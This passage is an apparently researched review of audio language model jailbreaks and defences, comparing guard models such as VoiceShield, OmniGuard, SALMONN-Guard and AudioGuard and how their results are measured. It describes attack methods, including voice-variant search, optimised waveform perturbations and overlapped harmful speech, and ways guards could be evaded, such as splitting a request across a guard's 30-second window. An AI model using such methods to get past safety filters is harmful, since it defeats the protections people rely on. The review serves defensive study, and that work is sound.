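# Defending audio language models against jailbreaks: guard models, training-free methods and training-based methods compared

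## How audio jailbreaks work and how defences are measured

An audio language model takes speech and other sound directly as input and answers in text or speech. Voice assistants are the most familiar use. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model complies anyway. An attacker can change only the words given to a text model, but with an audio model they can also change how those words sound, for example by using another voice, lowering the audio quality, or adding noise that a listener barely notices.

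Defences fall into three families. Guard models are separate classifiers or language models that screen inputs or outputs and can block them. Training-free defences change the prompt, the audio or the model's internal numbers while it runs. Training-based defences change the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Any of these defences can also make a system refuse harmless requests, and some add delay, so a defence can't be judged only by how much it reduces successful attacks. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks as mature and defences as underdeveloped.

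### From sound wave to answer

In early voice systems, a speech recogniser transcribed the audio and an ordinary text model answered the transcript. This cascade discards tone of voice and adds delay, as Chen, Yu and colleagues point out in *The Alignment Curse* (2026). Newer models skip the transcript and instead combine an audio encoder, a projector (which some developers call an "adapter") and a language model.

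Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that many defence papers use as their test bed, converts a spoken request into vectors in several steps. At 16,000 samples per second, a six-second request starts as a waveform of 96,000 numbers. According to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), the front end slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps and converts the sound into 128 frequency channels. The result is a Mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency, here about 600 columns wide and 128 rows high. An encoder taken from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, then turns the columns into vectors. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) notes that pooling leaves roughly one vector per 40 milliseconds, which gives about 150 vectors for the six-second request.

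Other models differ mainly in how much they compress the audio. In *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral's open speech model, a Whisper-based encoder produces 50 vectors per second and an adapter then reduces that number. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports 12.5 vectors per second, or 75 for the same six-second request, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports 6.25, or about 38.

The projector maps the audio vectors into the space where the language model keeps its vectors for written words. Chen and colleagues put the whole path in symbols. A waveform $w$ becomes a spectrogram $\phi(w)$; encoder and projector together, $f_a$, produce the audio vectors $A = f_a(\phi(w))$; the written prompt supplies text vectors $T$; and the language model receives both as one sequence $M = (T, A)$. It then produces the answer $y$ piece by piece:

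$$p_\theta(y \mid M) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, M)$$

The same weights $\theta$ process both kinds of vector. That is why safety training on text has any effect on speech at all.

### Why refusals learned from text carry over only in part

Developers typically train the encoder and projector first, with the language model frozen, so that speech lands near the matching text. Then they unfreeze the language model and train everything together. If a spoken request and its written twin end up as nearly the same internal state, the model should treat them alike, and Chen and colleagues prove a version of this. Let $\delta$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the internal states that speech and text produce. Then for any class of answers $U$,

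$$\left| P_{\text{audio}}(U) - P_{\text{text}}(U) \right| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Above $\delta = 2$, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Close alignment carries both refusals and text jailbreaks over to speech. A jailbreak that works with probability $\tau$ in writing works with probability at least $\tau - \sqrt{\delta/2}$ when spoken. In a cascade, $\delta$ is zero, so refusals and jailbreaks transfer fully.

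*SARSteer* (2025) found that harmful and safe requests separate differently inside the model in speech than in text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) argues that audio models inherit their refusal of harmful spoken requests from text training, and that no audio safety data has reinforced it. The three models it tested initially gave harmful answers to between 0.19 and 7.69 percent of spoken prompts from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless audio that resembled harmful content raised that rate to 87.12 percent in the worst case, Kimi-Audio. Audio Flamingo 3, trained on samples from the same dataset, peaked at about 32 percent. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the damage had to be in the language model, which the researchers found still detected harmful content but no longer refused it.

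Speaking a harmful request is not in itself a jailbreak. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave eight model variants the same requests as text and as speech, wherever the model accepted both. Without any jailbreak, every open model and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91 percent of the time, and speech lowered the rate only slightly. Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech (92.1 percent) than in English text (82.5 percent). Under jailbreaks spread over several turns, refusal rates fell sharply in both formats, and further in text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) likewise found that neither format was consistently less safe, as Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text.

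When models are less safe with speech than with text, the gap is large. Gemini-3-Pro leaked credentials such as account numbers in 23.9 percent of written tests and 81.2 percent of spoken tests with varied speakers and background sound. When a child's voice asked for something only an adult should do, GPT-4o-Audio gave a direct answer every time, whereas strong text models given the same words and a written note that the speaker was a child warned or declined in 92.5 percent of cases. Plain refusals therefore mostly carry over from text to speech, but safeguards that depend on how something sounds do not.

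### Semantic, acoustic and signal attacks

A semantic attack works through what the speaker says. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort these attacks into three types: spoken versions of ordinary text jailbreaks, role-play or fiction that gives the request an innocent setting, and harmful requests buried among harmless ones. The audio can be clean, so a defence that looks only for odd sounds may have nothing to detect. A defence that works from a transcript at least has the words that carry the attack.

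Acoustic attacks keep a request's intent but change the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking style. Feng and colleagues also include changes of language in this category, although translation changes the words. These attacks exploit uneven safety training, which can lead a model to refuse a request in one voice and answer it in another. A single change of voice may have little effect, but an attacker can run a best-of-N search, which tries N variants and succeeds if any of them works. In Feng and colleagues' test of ten models, such a search raised the attack success rate on undefended models from 7 to 46 percent.

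A signal attack changes the sound and usually keeps the words. Crude signal attacks use ordinary audio processing, such as compression or echo. Others compute a small perturbation aimed at a particular model, which is easier with sound than with text because audio samples, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) compared random noise with optimised perturbations on four research models. Random noise broke fewer than 8 percent of the refusals, while optimised perturbations broke 93 to 97 percent, even though they had less than a millionth of the speech's energy. Feng and colleagues put attacks that search over the model's internal audio representations in a separate class, but the principle is the same.

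### Where each defence acts

| Point on the path | The six-second request in Qwen2-Audio | Defences that can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 96,000 samples | Input guard; training-free noise or filtering |
| Mel-spectrogram | about 600 × 128 values | Training-free changes to chosen frequency bands |
| Encoder and projector | about 150 vectors | Training-based changes to the weights |
| Language model | text and audio vectors in one sequence | Defensive prompt; steering or patching of activations; safety fine-tuning |
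| Answer | words, or speech made from them | Output guard |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Steering shifts these numbers and patching replaces them. Both methods count as training-free because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Where a defence acts also affects who can use it. Someone who can only reach a model through an API can add a guard or a prompt, but steering activations or retraining the model requires access to its weights.

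### Attack success, benign refusals and what they hide

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer. Feng and colleagues write it as follows, with $\tilde{x}_i$ for the altered version of harmful request $i$, $M(\tilde{x}_i)$ for the answer, and a judge $E$ that returns 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is not:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

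The benign refusal rate is the share of $m$ harmless requests $x_j$ that the system turns away. Here $\hat{o}_j$ is the final output of the whole system, guard included, and $R$ returns 1 for a refusal:

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x_j, \hat{o}_j)$$

Suppose an undefended model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 attacked requests and refuses 5 of 100 harmless ones, for rates of 0.40 and 0.05. Adding a guard changes the rates to 0.10 and 0.20. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. If one request in a hundred is an attack, then out of 10,000 requests the guard prevents 30 harmful answers and refuses 1,485 more harmless requests. Ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals than this, because benign test sets include sensitive subjects (one example in the judge's instructions is a story whose main character uses heroin). Still, the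 refusal rate on harmless requests deserves at least as much attention as the rate of harmful answers.

A hundred requests is also a small sample. If the true success rate is 10 percent, chance alone can move the measured rate by about six percentage points either way. The measured rate also depends on how many tries each attack gets. If one try succeeds 5 percent of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of twenty tries succeeds $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent, of the time. Feng and colleagues allow twenty tries for acoustic and signal attacks but only one for each semantic attack, so part of the gap between those classes in their results comes from the difference in tries.

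A model that mishears a request can look safe, so Peri and colleagues count a jailbreak only if the answer is both unsafe and relevant to the question. SpeechGPT, an early speech model in their comparison, gave safe answers to 61.3 percent of harmful spoken questions, but answers that were both safe and relevant to only 43.9 percent. Defences that alter the audio can look effective for a similar reason, because enough noise will stop any attack but will also stop the model from understanding ordinary requests.

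Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said, so one wrong word in twenty gives 5 percent. Researchers use it to check that attack audio still carries the request, and it can also show how much a defence damages ordinary speech. Wang and colleagues discard clips above 5 percent, while Feng and colleagues accept English clips up to 25 percent. Strict filtering can remove more clips in some accents than in others, which matters because acoustic attacks vary the accent. In *VoxSafeBench*, a strict filter removed 9.2 percent of African English clips and 6.8 percent of Indian English clips, against 1.4 to 5.3 percent across the Chinese varieties.

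Another language model usually serves as the judge $E$ or $R$, because nobody reads all the answers. Researchers usually check the judge by having people label a sample and computing kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. Feng and colleagues report 0.858 for attack success and 0.813 for benign refusals. Wang and colleagues report 0.78 for harder judgements about tone and setting, using three language models and three people. These values are respectable, but judges in different papers follow different instructions, so small differences between their results mean little. A judge of refusals also ignores quality, so it counts even a vague, useless reply to a harmless request as an answer.

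Finally, a guard can either increase or reduce delay. In the test by Feng and colleagues, the guard VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds per request. For requests that every model rejected, adding the guard cut the average time from 2.789 to 1.959 seconds, because a blocked request never reaches the language model. For requests that every model answered, the average rose from 6.345 to 6.573 seconds. These four averages include the time taken by the judge, which a product would not run, and the sets of requests measured with and without the guard differ somewhat. Guards are harder to use in live conversation. Qwen3.5-Omni processes incoming speech in chunks to keep delay low, and a guard that needs the complete recording would lose part of that gain.

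### What the attacker can see, and whether the attacker reacts

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A transfer attack falls between the two, because the attacker optimises a perturbation on one model and then tries it on another. Peri and colleagues found that transfer attacks succeeded far less often, averaging about 10 percent compared with about 90 percent for attacks with white-box access.

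Evaluations differ in how much access the attacker has to the model and, separately, in whether the attack takes the defence into account. In a static test, the evaluators prepare the attacks without regard to the defence, then compare how many succeed with it off and on. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the defended system. Best-of-N search falls between the two, because it generates variants without regard to the defence but counts as successful if any of them gets past it.

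Peri and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a simple defence that adds random noise to the incoming speech. In the static test, the attack success rate fell from between 90 and 94 percent to at most 8.1 percent at every noise level they tried. An attacker who knew about the noise could still evade the defence, but with less success and a more audible perturbation. The noise therefore gives some protection, but much less than the static result alone would suggest.

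### What each kind of evidence can show

Most evidence about a particular defence comes from the people who built it. *AEGIS* (2026), a recent and fairly careful example, tests its defence on six models and three jailbreak benchmarks, including a setting in which no data from the benchmark under test was used in training. It also compares the defence with four published rivals under the same metrics, but only on Qwen2-Audio, and its developers chose the benchmarks and ran the rivals themselves. Tests like this establish that a method can work, but they are poor grounds for ranking it above another method whose developers used different models and a different judge.

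Ranking defences requires testing them all with the same requests, models and judge, as Feng and colleagues did, but this limits how many defences and attacks a study can cover. Their study compared one guard and one defensive prompt on ten open models and left out training-based defences, steering and adaptive white-box attacks. Such a comparison can therefore show only which of the tested defences did better against the tested attacks.

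Theorems and mechanism audits address why a defence should work. The bound of Chen and colleagues holds for any model, but it is informative only once someone has measured $\delta$ and found it small. In a mechanism audit, researchers look inside the model for the cause that the developers claim, much as Roh and colleagues did when they separated harm detection from refusal. If a defence works for reasons other than the claimed ones, its good results are weaker evidence that it will work on a new model or against a new attack.

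Adaptive tests come closest to real deployment conditions. One successful attack proves that the defence can fail against someone with the same access and resources. Failed attacks don't prove that the defence is secure, though they are stronger evidence for it when the attacker tried harder.

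## Guard models: designs and their developers' tests

Guard models differ mainly in what they take as input: a transcript, the output of a speech encoder, the protected model's internal numbers, or the whole recording and any typed text. The input limits which attacks a guard can detect, however well it is trained, so a guard that works from a transcript cannot detect a gunshot in the recording.

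### What a transcript keeps and what it loses

The simplest design chains two existing tools. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech, a text classifier scores the transcript for categories such as fraud or self-harm, and the system refuses if a score is too high. The developer can later read the transcript to see what triggered the refusal.

In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the delay of this chain at 250 to 320 milliseconds, most of it from transcription. They also cite word error rates of 8 to 12 percent on noisy speech. If the recogniser transcribes "transfer 1000" as "transfer 100", the classifier screens the wrong request. The team works at Emvo, a voice AI company that offers a competing design, so its case against transcripts deserves some caution.

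Wrong words in a transcript are probably a smaller problem than sounds the transcript leaves out. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists audio risks drawn from the published safety policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. Some of these risks, such as gunfire, screams and a cloned voice of a public figure, leave little or no trace in a transcript. Others depend on a combination of words and voice, such as sexual content in a child's voice, and the transcript records only the words.

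Transcripts work well when the harm is in the words. ContentGuard, one half of Kang and colleagues' guard, joins the Whisper-Large-v3 recogniser to a text classifier built on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. It correctly classified 93.6 percent of the spoken clips in the team's own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, as safe or unsafe. It also scored 100 percent on AdvWave, a set of attacks that perturb the waveform. A perturbation aimed at an audio language model probably leaves the words clear enough for a separate recogniser.

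Part of that accuracy came from training on imperfect transcripts, which Kang and colleagues made by passing their training text through a speech synthesiser and then a recogniser. This raised accuracy on the spoken clips from 90.2 to 93.6 percent. The classifier remains weaker in languages other than English. A version trained only on English reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.862 in English but 0.573 in Japanese and 0.562 in Hindi. The Japanese and Hindi scores were still well above the untrained model's.

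When building AudioSafetyBench, Kang and colleagues discarded unsafe clips that off-the-shelf transcript moderation had already flagged, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often such moderation is good enough.

### Classifying features instead of words

VoiceShield, the guard that Ranjan and colleagues built, makes its decision without a transcript. It converts the audio into a Mel-spectrogram, pads or cuts it to 30 seconds, and feeds it to the encoder of Whisper-small. The encoder returns 1,500 vectors $e_t$, which the guard averages into one:

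$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t, \qquad T = 1500$$

A small two-layer network then turns $h$ into a probability that the clip is malicious, and the guard blocks the clip if the probability exceeds a threshold. Whisper's decoder can transcribe the clip in parallel, but the classification doesn't require the transcript. The encoder and decoder stay frozen, so only about 130,000 weights need training.

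Ranjan and colleagues consider it an advantage that averaging favours whatever lasts through a clip over brief events, but this may also help an attacker. A two-second harmful phrase supplies 100 of the 1,500 vectors, less than 7 percent of the average. The encoder mixes information between neighbouring moments, so the phrase is diluted somewhat less than that share suggests. Still, dilution may help explain why Feng and colleagues found that VoiceShield did little against harmful requests buried among harmless ones.

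The training data covers a narrower problem than jailbreaks in general. Voice actors recorded 6,310 English clips in studios, averaging eight seconds. The 4,310 safe clips include requests for the weather, a timer or a joke. The 2,000 malicious clips are attacks on a voice agent, such as attempts to extract a password, impersonate an administrator or override the agent's instructions. The data has no separate category for requests for dangerous information, the usual subject of jailbreak benchmarks.

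On 947 clips held out from the same collection, VoiceShield caught 293 of 300 malicious clips and flagged one of 647 safe ones. With so few malicious clips, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1 to 5 percent. Ranjan and colleagues give the miss rate at the default threshold of 0.2 as 2.33 percent in one place. In another, they give it as 2.00 percent and list 2.33 percent for a threshold of 0.5. This discrepancy is minor, since it amounts to a single clip.

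Of the seven missed clips, four had heavy background noise, two were phrases shorter than two seconds, and one used an attack pattern absent from the training data. The one false alarm came from a clip of a speaker with a non-native accent and another voice overlapping. Noise, short phrases, accents and overlapping voices are all common on real phone calls but rare in studio recordings.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, take their features from the protected model itself. (The work appeared at the EMNLP conference under the title *MULTIGUARD*.) Their idea is to find a layer of the model where a spoken sentence and its written twin produce similar vectors, then train a harm classifier on that layer. To find it, they compute a score for each layer. Let $a_i$ be the layer's average vector for clip $i$ and $t_i$ its average vector for the matching transcript:

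$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i, t_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(a_i, t_j)$$

The first term is the average similarity of matching pairs, and the second is that of mismatched pairs. If matching pairs averaged 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.3, the layer would score 0.5. Verma and colleagues ran 636 clips and transcripts through LLaMA-Omni, an open speech model with 8 billion parameters, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32. A small network uses the average vector at that layer to label the request harmful or harmless.

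OmniGuard uses the layer where speech and its transcript produce the most similar vectors, and that layer is likely to hold less information about voice, tone and background. OmniGuard may therefore miss much of what a transcript guard misses, even though it never produces a transcript. Verma and colleagues didn't test it on harms that aren't in the words.

OmniGuard's developers trained its classifier on speech synthesised from about 2,800 English text examples, half of them harmful. Its accuracy averaged 93.1 percent across nine sets of spoken prompts, ranging from 82.0 percent on a set of toxic and harmless comments to 98.9 percent on AdvBench. For comparison, the developers gave LlamaGuard 3, a widely used text guard from Meta, the exact written text of six of these sets, so it faced no transcription errors. LlamaGuard 3 was slightly better on two sets but far behind on others, such as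 SaladBench, where it scored 67.0 percent against OmniGuard's 94.2. On the sets where it was far behind, its errors came from classifying the text, so a better speech recogniser wouldn't have helped.

OmniGuard has two limits that VoiceShield doesn't share. It needs access to the protected model's internals, so it can't protect models that a developer can reach only through an API. It also depends on how well the protected model interprets the audio, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. If the model misinterprets a clip, the classifier receives vectors that reflect the error.

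### One judge for speech, sound and text

SALMONN-Guard is a full audio language model that screens requests to another model. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the encoder, projector and language model of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 8,545 harmful and 1,828 harmless examples. The guard takes a recording together with any typed question. If it classifies the combination as harmful, it outputs a refusal; otherwise the request goes to the protected model.

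The team built a benchmark, SACRED-Bench, around attacks that this design should catch but a text filter should miss. In the first kind, harmful speech overlaps with harmless speech. In the second, harmful sounds play underneath harmless speech. In the third, two speakers discuss something harmful, and a typed question that looks innocent on its own refers to what they said. Human listeners could make out the harmful content in nearly all of a small sample of the overlapping clips, so the attacks don't depend on hidden signals.

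"Attack success" has an unusual meaning in two-thirds of this scheme. For both kinds of overlap, the model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clip is suitable for a child, and the attack succeeds if the model fails to recognize the harm. This measures recognition, so an attack can succeed without producing a harmful answer. Only the dialogues test whether a model complies with a request, and even there a confused answer counts as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse.

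Yang and colleagues' summary says attack success fell from 66 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters fully on, to about 20 percent with SALMONN-Guard. Their detailed results give 66.75 and 11.32 percent. Both figures come from the same test set, but the researchers scored Gemini and the guard separately and never placed Gemini or any other model behind the guard, so the figures don't compare one model with and without it. A fairer baseline is Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model they built the guard from, which failed 92.83 percent of the time. The drop from there to 11.32 percent shows that the training had a large effect on these attacks.

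The averages depend on how many clips of each kind the test contained, and the published counts don't match the published averages. Yang and colleagues list 717 dialogues and 1,364 clips with harmful background sound. With those counts, the overall rates would be 73.2 percent for Gemini and 9.0 percent for the guard. The published averages are correct only if the two counts are swapped, but the guard does far better than Gemini in both cases.

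SALMONN-Guard failed to refuse 14.08 percent of the dialogues. It gave a harmful answer in 2.15 percent and misunderstood the request in the other 11.93 percent. The misunderstood requests still count as misses because, in use, any request the guard doesn't refuse goes to the protected model, which may understand it. The guard's miss rate is therefore the full 14.08 percent, and how many of those requests get a harmful answer depends on the protected model.

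Newer guards of this type write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *OmniGuard* (2025), unrelated to Verma and colleagues' guard of the same name, does this for text, images, video and audio. So does *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), whose 7-billion-parameter version averaged 86.39 percent on harmful prompts but 72.85 percent on harmful responses across the four formats. Written reasoning makes a decision easier to audit, but generating it probably adds delay.

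### Why AudioGuard splits the job in two

Kang and colleagues argue against using a single judge because training one requires recordings labelled for both sound and content, which are expensive to collect. They add that a single judge has to serve products with different needs. A voice-cloning service mainly needs to identify whose voice is in a clip, while a voice chat service mainly needs to identify what people are saying. Rewording the judge's prompt to switch between these tasks can make its behaviour unreliable.

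AudioGuard runs two detectors side by side. ContentGuard transcribes the speech and scores the text for 15 kinds of harmful content. SoundGuard works directly on the waveform, using a small network on top of a pretrained speaker encoder. It gives each cue on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1. The cues include a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or forced entry.

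Written rules then turn the scores into a decision. Let $s_k$ be SoundGuard's score for cue $k$ and $c_\ell$ ContentGuard's score for content risk $\ell$. Rule $r$ applies only if every score it names reaches its threshold $\tau$:

$$\phi_r(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{c}) = \Big(\bigwedge_{k \in S_r} s_k \ge \tau_k\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{\ell \in C_r} c_\ell \ge \tau_\ell\Big)$$

For example, a rule against sexual content in a child's voice might set both thresholds at 0.5. A clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content would trigger it. The same words from an adult might score only 0.1 for a child's voice, so the rule wouldn't apply. A stricter product could add a rule on content alone. The system uses a ranked list of rules to decide whether to allow the clip, block it or send it for review. Developers can change a rule without retraining either detector.

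SALMONN-Guard weakens the argument about data, since roughly 10,000 examples were enough to train a single judge. But those examples needed only a harmful or harmless label, and a judge that had to name the speaker or the sound would need much more data. The argument about flexibility seems stronger, though rules cover only the combinations that someone thought to write down. AudioGuard takes no typed text, so it can't weigh an innocent-looking question against the recording it refers to. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, puts the two guards in the same class, but neither team tested the other's guard.

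Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models prompted to act as judges. A prediction counted as correct only if both the sound label and the content label were right. Across seven test sets, average accuracy was 87.1 percent for AudioGuard, 74.0 percent for Gemini 3 and 67.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The gap between AudioGuard and Gemini 3 was much wider on the spoken clips from AudioSafetyBench, where AudioGuard scored 83.2 percent and Gemini 3 scored 35.7 percent.

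Most of that wider gap comes from identifying speakers. The prompt asked each general model to name the celebrity in a clip, which SoundGuard had been specially trained to do. A model that answered "Unknown Speaker" got no credit for recognising harmful content. On content alone, ContentGuard's text classifier scored 93.6 percent and Gemini 3 scored 93.4. The same prompt didn't mention gunfire, screams or any other sound event, which makes the comparison on clips without speech hard to interpret. AudioGuard is clearly better at enforcing a policy about particular voices, but the evidence that it is better at catching harmful requests is weak.

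The results are also inconsistent. On clips made with the voice generator ElevenLabs, Kang and colleagues report 89.0 percent for the full system but 79.0 percent for SoundGuard alone. The full system can't score higher than either of its parts if a prediction counts only when both labels are right. The overall average is therefore best read as approximate.

### False alarms and delay

| Guard and developers | Harm detection in the developers' test | False alarms | Delay |
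|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceShield, Ranjan and colleagues | 97.7% of 300 malicious clips | 1 of 647 safe clips | 45–120 ms on two graphics cards; 250–300 ms on a laptop processor |
| OmniGuard, Verma and colleagues | 93.1% average accuracy on nine sets | no separate rate for audio | 0.04 s on text prompts, beyond the model's own work |
| SALMONN-Guard, Yang and colleagues | 88.7% of 2,481 attacks | 0 of 400 harmless clips | not reported |
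| AudioGuard, Kang and colleagues | 87.1% average accuracy, sound and content both right | no separate rate | 1.42 s |

The detection rates can't be used to rank these guards, because each row uses different clips and a different definition of harm. The low false alarm rates also depend on which harmless clips were tested. VoiceShield's harmless clips were everyday commands, far from anything an attacker would say. When Feng and colleagues tested VoiceShield on harmless requests closer to sensitive subjects, adding it raised the average benign refusal rate across ten models from 17.1 to 30.7 percent.

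SALMONN-Guard's 400 harmless clips were probably easy as well, since none of the nine undefended models raised false alarms on more than 4.75 percent of them. The clips are controls for the two kinds of overlap, so they don't measure how often the guard would refuse a harmless question about a harmless conversation.

Kang and colleagues collected 4,275 difficult harmless examples, such as news reports and safety training that contain alarming words or sounds, but merged the results into a single accuracy figure. Setting all of AudioGuard's thresholds to 0.1 cut its average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench from 86.6 to 35.8 percent, which suggests that false alarms rise steeply when an operator makes the guard stricter. A threshold of 0.9 cut accuracy to 40.4 percent, presumably because the guard then missed too much harmful material.

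Most of OmniGuard's test sets seem to contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent on them. Accuracy fell to 82.0 percent on the set that contains both toxic and harmless comments. Verma and colleagues don't say how many of the errors on that set were false alarms.

The reported delays also need careful comparison. OmniGuard's 0.04 seconds is probably the total for all 520 prompts in AdvBench, because the same comparison lists LlamaGuard 3 at 87 seconds, far too long for one prompt. OmniGuard adds little delay because the protected model has to process the request anyway and the guard adds only a small network, whereas VoiceShield has to run its own encoder and AudioGuard has to wait for a complete transcript. Kang and colleagues timed AudioGuard on a local graphics card but timed Gemini 3 (3.25 seconds) and GPT-Audio (2.54 seconds) over the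 internet. Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3, two smaller models they prompted as judges, were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate.

### What live conversation does to a guard

These delays are counted from when the guard has the whole recording. In a conversation, the system must first determine that a pause marks the end of the speaker's turn. A delay of 100 milliseconds after the last word is tolerable for an assistant that takes turns. But when a model listens and speaks at the same time, there may be no clear last word, and a guard that waits for one could let part of the answer through.

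VoiceShield's design makes the obvious fix, running the guard repeatedly on the audio so far, awkward. Its input is always 30 seconds long, so an early check would process mostly padding, and two of its seven misses were phrases shorter than two seconds. A request can also be harmless until its final words. If a call lasts longer than 30 seconds, the operator has to choose which part to keep, and an attacker could spread a request across the cut.

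Repeated checks multiply false alarms too. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.15 percent of safe clips, as VoiceShield did in its developers' test, and runs once a second during a ten-minute call. If the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{600} \approx 0.59$$

Neighbouring checks share most of their audio, so the real figure would be lower, but a false alarm rate that is negligible for single commands could still interrupt a large share of long calls. Ranjan and colleagues describe VoiceShield as a real-time guard based on its speed on complete clips, and report no test on continuous speech.

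A system can also screen its own answer while producing it, though researchers have studied this mainly for text. *FreoStream* (2026) describes guards that judge each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model generates it, using the user's request and the answer so far. They stop the answer at the first token they judge unsafe. These guards can react quickly, but they often block sensitive yet harmless content and lose accuracy under jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-level guards make unstable decisions because they judge fragments. It holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the model generates the next one.

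The same approach should suit spoken answers. Each sentence takes a few seconds to play, which gives the system time to check the next, so the listener would notice only the delay before the first. Neither of these text guards has a reported test on speech, and checking the words of an answer wouldn't detect a problem with the voice.

### Screening inside commercial voice products

There is far less evidence about the screening companies run inside their own voice products. Yang and colleagues say that providers mostly rely on safeguards that check only text, and they blame this for Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on SACRED-Bench. The results fit that explanation, since Gemini failed on 88.56 percent of clips with harmful background sound, which a text filter couldn't detect, compared with 37.25 percent of clips with overlapping speech. But the researchers observed only Gemini's answers, so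 they couldn't tell whether a separate filter had missed an attack or the model itself had failed to recognise it.

Kang and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio are also weak evidence about the companies' own screening. They measure how well each model follows a prompt to act as a judge, and Google and OpenAI may use quite different tools to protect their products. The ElevenLabs clips prove that some harmful requests get past the basic restrictions on voice generation, but the rate is unknown because the researchers kept examples that got through and did not report how many attempts were blocked.

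Emvo is an exception in publishing both its guard, VoiceShield, and its error rates. It reports a headline accuracy of 99.16 percent but advises customers to use VoiceShield as one layer among several, send borderline scores to a person, and not rely on it where a missed attack could do permanent damage. It gives no figures from live calls. None of these studies provides a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a delay for the filters inside Gemini, GPT-Audio and ElevenLabs. Feng and colleagues left commercial systems out of their comparison and warn that these systems' safeguards may differ substantially from those around open models.

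### Attacks unlike the training data

Developers usually test a guard on material that resembles its training data. Ranjan and colleagues randomly split one collection of studio recordings, so the training and test sets share the same kinds of script and recording conditions. Verma and colleagues used one speech synthesiser, Kokoro, for all of OmniGuard's audio training and for at least five of its nine test sets. Yang and colleagues were stricter about topics, keeping the sources that inspired SALMONN-Guard's training prompts out of their test, SACRED-Bench, although the training data and the test combine sounds in the same three ways. High scores under these conditions show that a guard has learned its task, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will handle unanticipated attacks.

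SALMONN-Guard has the best evidence of the four that it works on unfamiliar attacks. Yang and colleagues tested it on two types of jailbreak from an existing benchmark not used in its training, one that inserts harmful speech into a request and one that edits the sound of a recording. Attack success was 0 percent on 246 requests with inserted speech and 3 percent on the edited recordings, compared with 23.17 and 33 percent for the model they built the guard from. These results show real generalisation, although both attacks were weaker than those in SACRED-Bench and succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro only 13.41 and 23 percent of the time.

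OmniGuard's tests on text show that a guard can fail on an unfamiliar format. When Verma and colleagues disguised harmful requests as pieces of computer code, the guard's accuracy started close to 50 percent, no better than guessing on a balanced set. Fewer than five examples of each disguise brought it close to 100 percent. A small classifier is therefore easy to update, but only after someone has noticed the attack and collected examples, so the first users of a new attack would still get through.

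For audio, similar surprises could come from a new accent, a noisy phone line or a different way of mixing voices. Kang and colleagues tested a mild version by adding background noise to their spoken clips, which lowered AudioGuard's accuracy from 83.2 to 79.3 percent. Ranjan and colleagues didn't measure VoiceShield's performance on noise, phone-quality audio or particular accents, and they say it has no inherent ability to recognise an entirely new pattern of attack.

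All of these tests are static. Even the perturbed AdvWave clips that AudioGuard handled well were made to attack audio language models, not AudioGuard. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who neither optimises the audio nor sends repeated queries. A real attacker can do both, and can learn something about what the guard blocks from each refusal.

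## Changing the prompt or the audio: training-free defences at the input

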